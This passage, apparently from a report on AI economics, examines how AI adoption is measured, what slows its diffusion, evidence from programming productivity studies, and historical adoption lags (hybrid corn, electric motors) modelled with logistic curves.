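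In these percentages, a task counts as covered once its traffic passes a threshold, even if few of the country's workers use Claude for it. A score of 75% for programmers therefore doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of programming.

The measure also depends on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut report that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation occupations account for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure score that differed only in which product's conversations they used, then estimated with each how employment had changed in exposed occupations since late 2022. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Switching from Claude's consumer product to its business one reversed the sign of the estimate.

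They then reweighted the scores to match the occupations of the actual workforce. The estimated employment effect shrank by 42% when the conversations came from Microsoft's Copilot, and by 93% when they came from Claude, which made it indistinguishable from zero. Their rebuilt score uses each occupation's share of conversations, while Anthropic's observed exposure applies a threshold, so these corrections do not carry over directly. Observed exposure still has the same underlying problem, because a task done mostly by people who rarely use Claude may never reach the threshold.

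Sorting conversations into tasks by software introduces a second bias. Bick and colleagues explain that the software reads the text of a chat but usually does not know the user's job, so a lawyer polishing a brief and a scientist polishing a paper both look like editors. The software puts more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. When task-level results from the Bick survey and the records of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot are compared, no two sets have a correlation as high as 0.4.

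Observed exposure also comes out lower because it covers only one company's models and uses feasibility ratings from early 2023, before most of the progress that a 2026 scenario is about.

### Where 0.14 and 0.10 come from

Korinek and colleagues need a mid-2026 value for the affected share, *m*, and the diffusion share, *d*, to start their growth model. They take *m* from observed exposure. It averages 0.22 in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62.4% of workers, and 0.01 in all others:

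0.624 × 0.22 + 0.376 × 0.01 ≈ 0.14

They describe this as conservative. The records date from late 2025, tasks that Claude rarely handles add nothing to the score, and tasks where it only assists get half weight. Their work is not independent of the AI industry, since the Anthropic Institute published the paper and McCrory is an author of both works.

For *d*, they start from the Census figures of 18%, 32% and 23% (the share of firms whose workers use generative AI in their own tasks). They reason that all three are too high, because adopters use AI for few tasks and for only some instances of each. They set *d* at 0.10 by judgement, without a formula linking it to the survey results. A value of 0.10 would follow, for example, if the firms behind the 32% figure used AI for just under a third of the instances where it could help.

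The readings available to them, and to anyone else setting a starting value, measure different things:

| What is counted | Reading | Why it is not a diffusion share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | 18% | One use in two weeks is enough |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | Every employee of a user firm counts |
| Workers using generative AI for their job (Allen) | 41% | Occasional and constant users count equally |
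| Executives' working time (Yotzov and colleagues) | 1.5 hours a week | Covers one group, and includes no count of tasks |
| Tasks covered by Claude (Korinek and colleagues) | 14% | A task counts once use passes a threshold |

Multiplying *m* by *d* gives 0.014, so AI is involved in about 1.4% of the economy's work. That is within the 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours that Narayanan quoted, although his figures are older and hours are not the same as instances. Using the firm-level 18% instead of *d* would raise the result to 2.5%, and using the employment-weighted 32% would raise it to 4.5%, more than three times the original. The error also grows with time. Once every firm uses AI for something, the firm-level figure is 100%, while the diffusion share might still be 10%. The 200-lawyer firm already counts as an adopter, although it uses AI in 2.5% of its research questions.

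Using 0.14 for the affected share, *m*, partly double-counts slow adoption. *m* is supposed to describe what AI *can* do, but observed exposure counts only tasks that people already do with Claude. Slow adoption has therefore already lowered *m* to some extent, and multiplying by *d* lowers the result again for the same reason.

Suppose instead that AI could already help with half of all work, a figure that Korinek and colleagues place near the high end of feasibility ratings and use for 2030 in their extreme scenario. If AI is still involved in 1.4% of work, the diffusion share must be 0.028. Both pairs of numbers describe the same present, but if the models stopped improving tomorrow and everyone adopted them fully, AI's share of work would rise to 14% in the first case and 50% in the second. Anyone writing a scenario with slow capability growth and fast adoption should try both pairs.

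### Errors to look for in a published adoption rate

The most common mistake in reading the American data is to overlook a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a firm that used it only for marketing could reasonably say no. The rate was around 9% in the middle of 2025. Comparing that with the 18% at the end of the year gives the misleading impression that adoption doubled in six months. Poleg's *Firms using AI* therefore marks the change as a break in the chart.

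Growth rates can mislead even without a break in the series. Allen reports that adoption under the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, but from a base below 9%, that is about six percentage points at most. Headlines also sometimes use the share of firms that *expect* to use AI within six months, which was 20% to 23% in the Census Bureau's readings for the first months of 2026.

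Survey estimates of AI adoption may depend on which firms responded. The British Chambers of Commerce found that 54% of firms were using AI in March 2026, up from 35% in 2025, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). The government's first survey found 16% in 2025. Firm size does not explain the gap, since about 94% of the Chambers' respondents were small or medium-sized. But chambers of commerce are membership bodies, and their members may differ from other small firms. The Stanford HAI figure of 88% likewise refers to "surveyed organizations", so interpreting it requires knowing which organisations were surveyed.

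Surveys also differ in what they count as AI use. The law firm CMS contrasts the 35% of UK businesses that have officially adopted AI with the 55% of employees who use it, but the second figure includes use for education. Some surveys cover only generative AI, while others include older kinds, such as image-recognition software.

Finally, two percentages in the same paragraph may come from different measures. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI has reached 53% of the population, then ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%. If only 23 countries are above 28.3%, the world can hardly be at 53%, so the two figures must come from different measures. A planner who compared them directly would conclude that the United States was far behind the average country, when its rank puts it well ahead.

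## What slows adoption, and which obstacles better AI removes

People use AI for only a small part of the work it could help with. Better models will remove some of the obstacles but not others. One way to sort them is to imagine that every supplier replaced its model overnight with a much more capable one at the same price, and nothing else changed. A law firm that avoids a research tool because the tool invents cases could start using it the next morning. But a court rule requiring a named lawyer to check every line of a filing would still apply.

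A future like the IMF's baseline, in which AI reaches expert level but people are slow to use it, is plausible only to the extent that some obstacles to adoption remain as models improve. If better models removed every obstacle, slow adoption would only mean that the models weren't good enough yet, and such a future could not last long.

| Obstacle | What a much better model would change | What would remain |
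|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Fewer errors | Proving that errors are rare enough |
| Missing company context | Faster learning from documents and feedback | Knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Integration and data | Agents could operate old software and write the connections | Permissions, and records of what agents did |
| Human review | Less to correct, and AI could do some of the checking | Checks that the law or a customer demands from a person |
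| Reorganisation of work | Quicker changes to software | Agreement on new roles, prices and targets |
| Procurement and compliance | A stronger reason to hurry | Legal, security and budget approval |
| Liability and licensing | A better case for new rules | The old rules, until someone changes them |
| Public resistance | Perhaps nothing, or more to resist | The consent of voters, workers and customers |
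| Physical limits | Less computing per task | Power supply, construction, factories and experiments |

### Errors and missing knowledge

Models can be unreliable even at tasks that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote short questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model in a reference group got it wrong and at least three of four people got it right. They then added three close variants of each, changing details such as names or layout, and tested 18 models on the resulting 136 families of four questions.

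On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. A stricter measure is how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, which matters more to a company that wants to run a process thousands of times without supervision.

If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text. Clustering helps adopters because they can keep people on the kinds of task that models get wrong. The failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, since the researchers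 chose questions that models had failed. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt.

A better model would make fewer errors, but a company would still have to measure its error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time AI saves, recommends about 3/*q* clean audits before anyone skips review, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. The 3 matches a standard statistical rule. If the true error rate were *q*, 3/*q* audits in a row would be clean only about 5% of the time. For a limit of one error in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 clean audits. At 50 audits a week that takes 60 weeks, and the supplier will probably have changed the model by then.

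Skipping this step can lose more time than it saves. In one of the paper's simulated experiments, reviewers believed the AI drafter had an error rate of 3% when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When reviewers saw the true rate, they always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. The experimenters counted each error that reached the client as 600 minutes lost, so misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later.

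Better models would only partly solve the problem of missing context, because companies also contribute to it. A model that could read more and learn from correction would pick up a firm's habits faster. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each sector, or even in each firm. Privacy rules can also stop firms from sharing the data AI would learn from.

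### Connections, approvals and habits

Old systems can limit the gains from AI even when the staff and the models are good. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company where AI tools raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age alone may not explain the difference.

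An agent that can operate a computer screen as a person does would need fewer special connections to old software, but it would still need permission to use that software. Microsoft's *AI at Work* argues that a company's ability to use AI at scale depends on identity, permissions, access to business data and a record of what agents did. Microsoft sells all of these, but a bank would have trouble letting an agent move money without them.

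Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described procurement from the seller's side in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that individual developers and start-ups adopt products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months before large enterprises do. An enterprise has to put the product through legal, security and compliance checks. Its leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers. But Amodei also said that many enterprises now take shortcuts in procurement because the product is so useful. Better models therefore speed up approval, but they don't remove the need for it.

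Reorganising work is harder to speed up. In a March 2026 article, summarised by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, Karim Lakhani and colleagues call this the "last mile" problem and say companies should redesign their processes from scratch. This is advice rather than measured evidence, but a law firm that bills by the hour illustrates the difficulty. A better model that cuts a day's research to an hour makes the obstacle larger, because the firm loses most of the fee unless it also changes how it charges.

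### Rules, consent and physical limits

Law firms also face obstacles that no supplier can remove, and *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes three. Rules against practising law without a licence may stop consumers from getting legal help from AI, and other rules restrict which businesses can provide it. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more documents, each works faster but neither is more likely to win. Judges and other people in the process still work at human speed.

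Their argument is about law as a whole, but they make an exception for simple tasks with no opponent. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they expect AI to make drafting a will cheaper, for example. They also discuss a man who had a chatbot prepare a legal document and then paid a lawyer a fraction of the usual fee to check it. They add that bar associations might sue AI companies over such help, and might win.

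Public resistance is hard to measure because surveys of AI users miss the people who block projects. It can include strikes, customer boycotts and votes against data centres. A more capable model gives people who fear for their jobs more reason to object. It could also win some of them over if it were visibly safer or cheaper than what they have now.

Physical limits apply most strongly outside office work. In Amodei's example from medicine, even if AI discovered a cure, companies would still have to manufacture it and regulators would have to approve it. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach the public. Computing has physical limits too, since data centres take years to build and need electricity when they open. Better models may need less computing per task, but total demand for power can still rise if people give them many more tasks.

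### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor combine such obstacles into a general argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They hold that every stage between a new method and a changed economy has its own speed limit, so that speeding up one stage does not speed up the next. Narayanan lists the limits by stage:

- **Invention:** researchers crowd around the same popular ideas.
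- **Innovation:** developers have to turn a model that can do a task into a product that does it dependably.
- **Early adoption:** users have to learn what the product is good for and how to use it safely.
- **Later adaptation:** organisations, laws and norms have to change.

Adoption is most limited where mistakes can do serious harm, because developers cannot learn quickly by trial and error. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and its losses harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more driving, which produced more data, but safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

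They also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or health, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis predictor from the health-software company Epic shows why institutions are cautious. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been using the doctor's diagnosis to predict the disease.

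This is good evidence that institutions adopt prediction software slowly when errors can harm people, but weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which a doctor can use without the hospital buying anything.

### Can AI get around the institutions?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A sepsis predictor needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training, but the essay argues that a general model is so flexible, and so like a person to deal with, that fitting it into someone's work is "near-trivial". A lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal, sometimes against her employer's rules. The essay cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals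 rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

The critics also think that a few users matter more than the rest, especially AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company knows how to use its own models and faces little regulation, so it could use them to build better models without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. Once it had superintelligence, it could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The critics also doubt that learning from experience has to be slow. A teenager learns to drive in months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because their software needed so much data, and better AI might need far less. They accept that industry faces more barriers, because firms have to build robots and refit factories.

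*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are better comparisons for AI than the personal computer, and that they were widely adopted within years. Yet its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The two sides disagree mostly about how much AI will eventually change.

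Narayanan and Kapoor argued in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that making a product available is not the same as diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also noted that most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

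Narayanan and colleagues' main reply is that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious and better equipment exists. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In May 2026 they also accepted that there is mounting evidence that agents can work on their own for very long periods at certain kinds of task. This doesn't contradict the thesis, which already allows for fast progress in capability.

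Each side is right about different obstacles. Employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative avoid procurement, training and integration, but they cannot give it access to patient records, sign for its work or change how a hospital charges. Use that bypasses institutions should therefore grow quickly but stay shallow, which fits the surveys. However, the AI Futures Project has a fair objection to measuring depth in hours, because one short conversation can shape an important decision.

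### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

In the February interview, Patel raised the possibility with Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning that when a model cannot do something, people comfort themselves by saying that the ability is there and the economy just needs time. Patel argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learns with its copies, and an employer who has vetted one copy has vetted them all. Companies accept the trouble of hiring people, and pay them over $50 trillion in wages, because people are useful. If AI were as useful, Patel argued, companies would accept the smaller trouble of installing it.

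Patel has spent years building AI tools for his own podcast, yet he still hires people for tasks that start and end with text, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He rates the models' attempts at about seven out of ten and says he cannot coach a model over six months as he would an editor. Because he faces few procurement or compliance hurdles, his case is good evidence that the obstacle is a missing ability, although it is only one case.

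Amodei answered that diffusion takes time, though AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies. Staff have to change security permissions, and although the model can rewrite old programs, someone has to tell it to. He cited Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to about $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He agreed that today's models fall short of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He guessed that this would arrive in one to three years and that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one to five years later. That uncertainty limits how much computing capacity he is willing to buy.

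The revenue figures are inconclusive because the models improved while customers were adopting them. Amodei's better evidence is that start-ups adopted Claude Code months before large companies did. Both could buy the same product, so the delay must come from the large companies themselves.

Patel's and Amodei's explanations both fit low use in 2026, but they imply different futures. If Patel is right that the models lack an essential ability, such as learning on the job, use will level off soon after progress stops. If researchers supply that ability, use will jump, because AI will then be easier to take on than a junior employee. If Amodei is right that slow diffusion is the main cause, firms will keep increasing their use of today's models for years as approvals come through and staff learn, even if the models never improve again. A breakthrough would then raise use more gradually. Amodei's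 explanation is therefore more reassuring to a lender worried about a technical plateau, while one who expects a breakthrough just before the loan falls due would prefer Patel's.

Three kinds of evidence could separate the explanations:

- **Use of an unchanged model.** If existing customers keep finding more work for the same model, diffusion is still under way.
- **Users with few institutional obstacles.** If freelancers and small firms hand over whole jobs while large firms don't, the large firms' procedures are the likely cause. If the small firms also keep hiring people, the models probably lack something.
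- **The weeks after a release.** If use jumps before anyone has had time to reorganise, the old model's limits were holding it back.

### The evidence from programming

Programming is the best test available because the models are strong at it, developers can install the tools themselves, and software platforms record the results. Programming is also more favourable to AI than most other jobs. Amodei argued that coding agents don't need to learn on the job because they can read the whole codebase. Patel replied that few other jobs keep such a complete written record.

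The company that He and colleagues studied faced few obstacles to adopting AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

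Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers gained only about 12% when they started using AI, and more with experience. The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and that changes affecting everyone caused the rest of the increase. Two stricter methods produced smaller and less certain estimates. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though productive developers may simply have more use for AI.

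The work then piled up at review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The company responded by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something like this. They argued that if a person has to approve everything an AI does, either the person starts approving things without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. So far the company has not visibly suffered, since developers did not have to reverse or repair more of their changes than before. But AI relieved the review bottleneck only because the company was free to use it for review, and a hospital or a law firm might not be.

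*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured AI's effect on both writing code and releasing software. It matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. AI tools that only complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) by 30%.

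They explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their estimate of how easily extra code can substitute for that work, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, which is low. For a single stage where code *C* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and, for illustration, have equal weight, output is

*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

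If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A better code-writing model would therefore add almost nothing at that stage, while one that could take over some of the human work might add a lot.

After software is finished, people still have to start using it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data do not cover software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

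The two studies disagree on whether new models help. He and colleagues found that gains came with months of practice, with no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases, which favours Amodei's explanation. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the comparison is imprecise, and it would miss any benefit that reached everyone at once. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains in coding grew with each generation of tools and followed the dates of major model launches, which supports Patel's view that limits in earlier models had held developers back. Neither Amodei's nor Patel's explanation accounts for the gap between 180% more commits and 30% more software releases, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's separate speed limits better.

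## Estimating how long adoption takes

Obstacles explain why people use AI for less than they could, but planners also need dates for their scenarios. The length of an adoption lag depends on which event it is measured from and what level of use counts as adoption, and changing either can shift the estimate by decades. The lags of earlier technologies are a reasonable first guess, which planners can then adjust for how AI differs.

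### Hybrid corn and electric motors

The classic study of adoption, *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), tracked the use of hybrid corn seed by state and by smaller crop-reporting district. American farmers began buying this seed, which breeders make by crossing different strains, in the 1930s. Almost everywhere, the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Griliches could therefore summarize each area's history with three numbers: when the rise began, how fast it was, and the share at which it levelled off.

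Griliches dated the start of adoption from the year when hybrids reached 10% of an area's corn acreage. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warns against blaming southern farmers for the delay. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so southern farmers spent much of the gap waiting for suitable seed. Likewise, a lawyer's adoption lag should be measured from when a usable legal tool appears, which may be well after the release of the model behind it.

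Once good seed was available, farmers switched fastest where they had most to gain. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more almost everywhere, so farmers with good land gained more bushels and those with large farms gained more income. On Griliches's scale, a speed of 1.00 means an area took four years to go from planting hybrids on 12% of its acreage to planting them on 88%, and a speed of 0.5 means it took eight. The final share of acreage planted with hybrids also depended on profit. It was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but only 30% to 60% in the dry west of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

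Almost no farmers planted all their corn with hybrids the first time they tried them, so the share of farmers who had tried hybrids was higher than the share of corn acreage planted with them. A survey asking farmers whether they planted any hybrid corn would not have measured how much they planted, just as a survey asking firms whether they use AI doesn't measure how much they use it.

Electric motors took much longer. American factories probably first used them to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). By 1900, motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive power (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts electricity's share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Motors therefore took about 36 years from their first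 factory use to supply half of the power.

In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity at first replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. Devine describes a Connecticut textile mill where a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine. That last change allowed single-storey buildings, machines laid out in the order of the work, and repairs to one section without stopping the rest. A law firm that adds an AI research tool but still bills by the hour has similarly adopted a new technology without changing the business around it.

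*The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) used this history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. Factory owners had good reason not to scrap plants that still worked, so redesign often waited for new buildings. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new designs site by site. David and Wright add causes that had little to do with motors. Utilities cut their prices from about 1914, the 1920s were a good time to invest, and industrial wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to other prices after mass immigration from Europe ended. With different politics, the same technology might have taken ten years longer or shorter to spread, so the 36 years it took are a rough guide.

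### Lags across countries

Two cases are too few for a base rate. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates from the shape of each country's data, without looking for a first user. In their model, use of a technology grows steeply just after it arrives and then more gradually, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to a 1788 patent, this method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method often fails on noisy data. In their 2008 draft, they discarded nearly a third of the estimates because these put adoption more than ten years before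 the invention.

The ship dates show why 45 years is the wrong number for a scenario about American firms. Much of that average is the time technologies took to reach poorer countries, and the period measured ends when a country first uses a technology, well before use is widespread.

The trend is more useful. The same draft reports that countries' adoption lags were 4.3 years shorter, on average, for each decade later a technology was invented. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found average lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But newer technologies are not always adopted quickly. The lag was 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power.

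Some of these differences come from the definitions. The lag for electric cars is measured from a prototype in 1973, while the lag for 4G is measured from its commercial launch in 2009. The 4G data also include everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Likewise, an AI lag will be shorter if measured from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 than from the research behind it, and having access to a chatbot is a looser definition of adoption than using one for most reports.

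Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling behind in how intensively they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted at about 53% of the intensity of advanced economies. Mobile networks are an exception, but the figures for them measure coverage rather than use.

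### The logistic curve

Griliches's S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, and his three numbers are close to the ones a planner needs for AI:

- The **ceiling**, *c*, is the share at which use eventually levels off.
- The **midpoint**, *t*₀, is the date when use reaches half of the ceiling. Growth in percentage points is fastest then.
- The **slope**, *k*, sets how quickly use goes from low to high. Doubling it halves the time between any two levels.

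The diffusion share *d* at time *t* is then

*d*(*t*) = *c* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

The formula is easier to use when rearranged. Divide the share already reached by the share still to come, *d*/(*c* − *d*), and take the natural logarithm. The result, the log odds, rises in a straight line by *k* every year:

ln(*d* / (*c* − *d*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*₀)

Once a planner has chosen a ceiling, any two points on the curve determine its slope. Korinek and colleagues use this method for three scenarios. All three start from a diffusion share of 0.10 in mid-2026 and have a ceiling of 1, meaning that people eventually use AI in every instance where it can help. By the start of 2030, the share is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the scenario.

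In the middle scenario, the odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 in mid-2026 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 at the start of 2030. Their logarithms are −2.197 and −0.405, so the log odds rise by 1.792 in 3.5 years, a slope of 0.512 a year. With a ceiling of 1, the share reaches half when the log odds reach 0. That is a rise of 2.197 from the mid-2026 level, which takes 2.197/0.512 = 4.3 years.

| Share at the start of 2030 | Log odds then | Rise since mid-2026 | Slope per year | Years from mid-2026 to half | Date of half |
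|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.386 | 0.811 | 0.23 | 9.5 | End of 2035 |
| 0.4 | −0.405 | 1.792 | 0.51 | 4.3 | Autumn 2030 |
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 2.603 | 0.74 | 3.0 | Mid-2029 |

The same arithmetic gives a slope of roughly 0.15 for electric motors, which went from about 5% of factory power in 1900 to 78% in 1929. At that pace, AI's diffusion share would be 0.16 at the start of 2030 and would reach half in about 2041. All three scenarios are faster than factory electrification but slower than adoption in a corn district with a slope of 1.00. At the corn district's pace, AI would reach half in 2.2 years.

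The ceiling of 1 is an assumption, and the western Kansas farmers are a reason to doubt it. People may never use AI for tasks where checking the result takes more effort than doing the work. If the ceiling were 0.5, reaching 0.4 by 2030 would require a slope of 0.79 instead of 0.51, and reaching 0.6 would be impossible. Griliches also found that ceilings can change, for example when better hybrids appear. More reliable models could similarly raise AI's ceiling.

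The curve's shape is also an assumption. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. This is less of a problem here because the diffusion share, like Griliches's share of acreage, cannot go above 1, whereas measures such as electricity use per person have no natural maximum. But adoption can still stall for years and then jump, for example when a court changes its rules, and a smooth curve would miss that.

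### Why early data cannot settle the curve

Griliches's curves explained at least 98% of the variation in the corn data, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Hybrid corn*. But fitting a curve to adoption that is nearly complete is much easier than predicting its course from the first few years.

Suppose surveys had measured AI's diffusion share every summer since 2023. One planner believes the ceiling is 1 and the slope is 0.51, as in the middle scenario. Another believes the ceiling is 0.25 and the slope is 0.62.

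| Date | Ceiling 1, slope 0.51 | Ceiling 0.25, slope 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Mid-2024 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Mid-2025 | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Mid-2026 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Mid-2028 | 23.6% | 17.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 40.0% | 21.4% |
| Mid-2036 | 94.9% | 24.9% |

Up to mid-2026 the two curves stay within half a percentage point of each other, a gap too small for any existing survey to detect. Even the US Census Bureau's estimates of how many firms use AI at all, which is simpler to measure, vary by more than that within months. By 2036, though, one planner expects people to use AI in nearly every case where it can help, and the other expects them to use it in a quarter of those cases.

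The curves agree early on because use that is far below its ceiling grows by a nearly constant percentage each year, whatever the ceiling is. The ceiling noticeably slows growth only as use approaches it. The steeper curve here has the lower ceiling, so a planner who estimated the slopes from early data and took a higher slope as a sign of higher eventual use would rank the two curves in the wrong order.

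More data will help, but mostly after the midpoint, when yearly gains in percentage points begin to shrink. The low curve reaches its midpoint in early 2027 and the high curve in autumn 2030. A lender deciding in late 2026 whether to finance a data centre cannot wait for either date. Testing the loan against both curves makes more sense than choosing the one that fits slightly better.

This problem also weakens arguments based on AI's slow start. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor too quickly conclude from AI's gradual effects that it resembles past technologies. The objection is fair, since fast and slow adoption can both begin gradually. It applies equally to anyone who extends a few years of rapid growth to the whole economy.

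### Will AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

If early data can't show which curve adoption will follow, a planner has to judge how closely AI resembles the historical cases. AI has some clear advantages over them. Most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, so they don't have to wait for a power station to be built or a local crop variety to be bred. Suppliers can update the software for every customer overnight, and prices are falling quickly. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, about 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, whereas electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power 17 years after their first use.

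The IMF (2025), in its magazine F&D, calls the productivity gains from information and communication technology unprecedented in speed and size compared with steam's early impact. It concludes that society has become better at exploiting new technologies.

Some recent surveys also imply steep slopes for first use. In the British government's survey, the share of businesses using AI doubled from 16% in about a year. Assuming a ceiling of 1, that is a slope of about 0.9, close to that of the four-year corn districts. But the Census Bureau's American figures barely moved between mid-December and early May, so the evidence is mixed even for first use.

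Changing how people work takes time. In Narayanan's words, "adoption happens at human speed". A farmer could try new seed in one field without rebuilding the farm, and a lawyer can ask a chatbot to improve a paragraph just as easily. Handing a whole case to an AI agent is more like redesigning a factory. David thought that computers might be harder to absorb than motors in one respect, because companies eventually have to replace worn-out factory buildings but can keep old data and procedures indefinitely.

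The evidence from programming supports both sides. One determined company doubled its developers' output within a year, but across GitHub, AI has raised the number of software releases far less than the amount of code.

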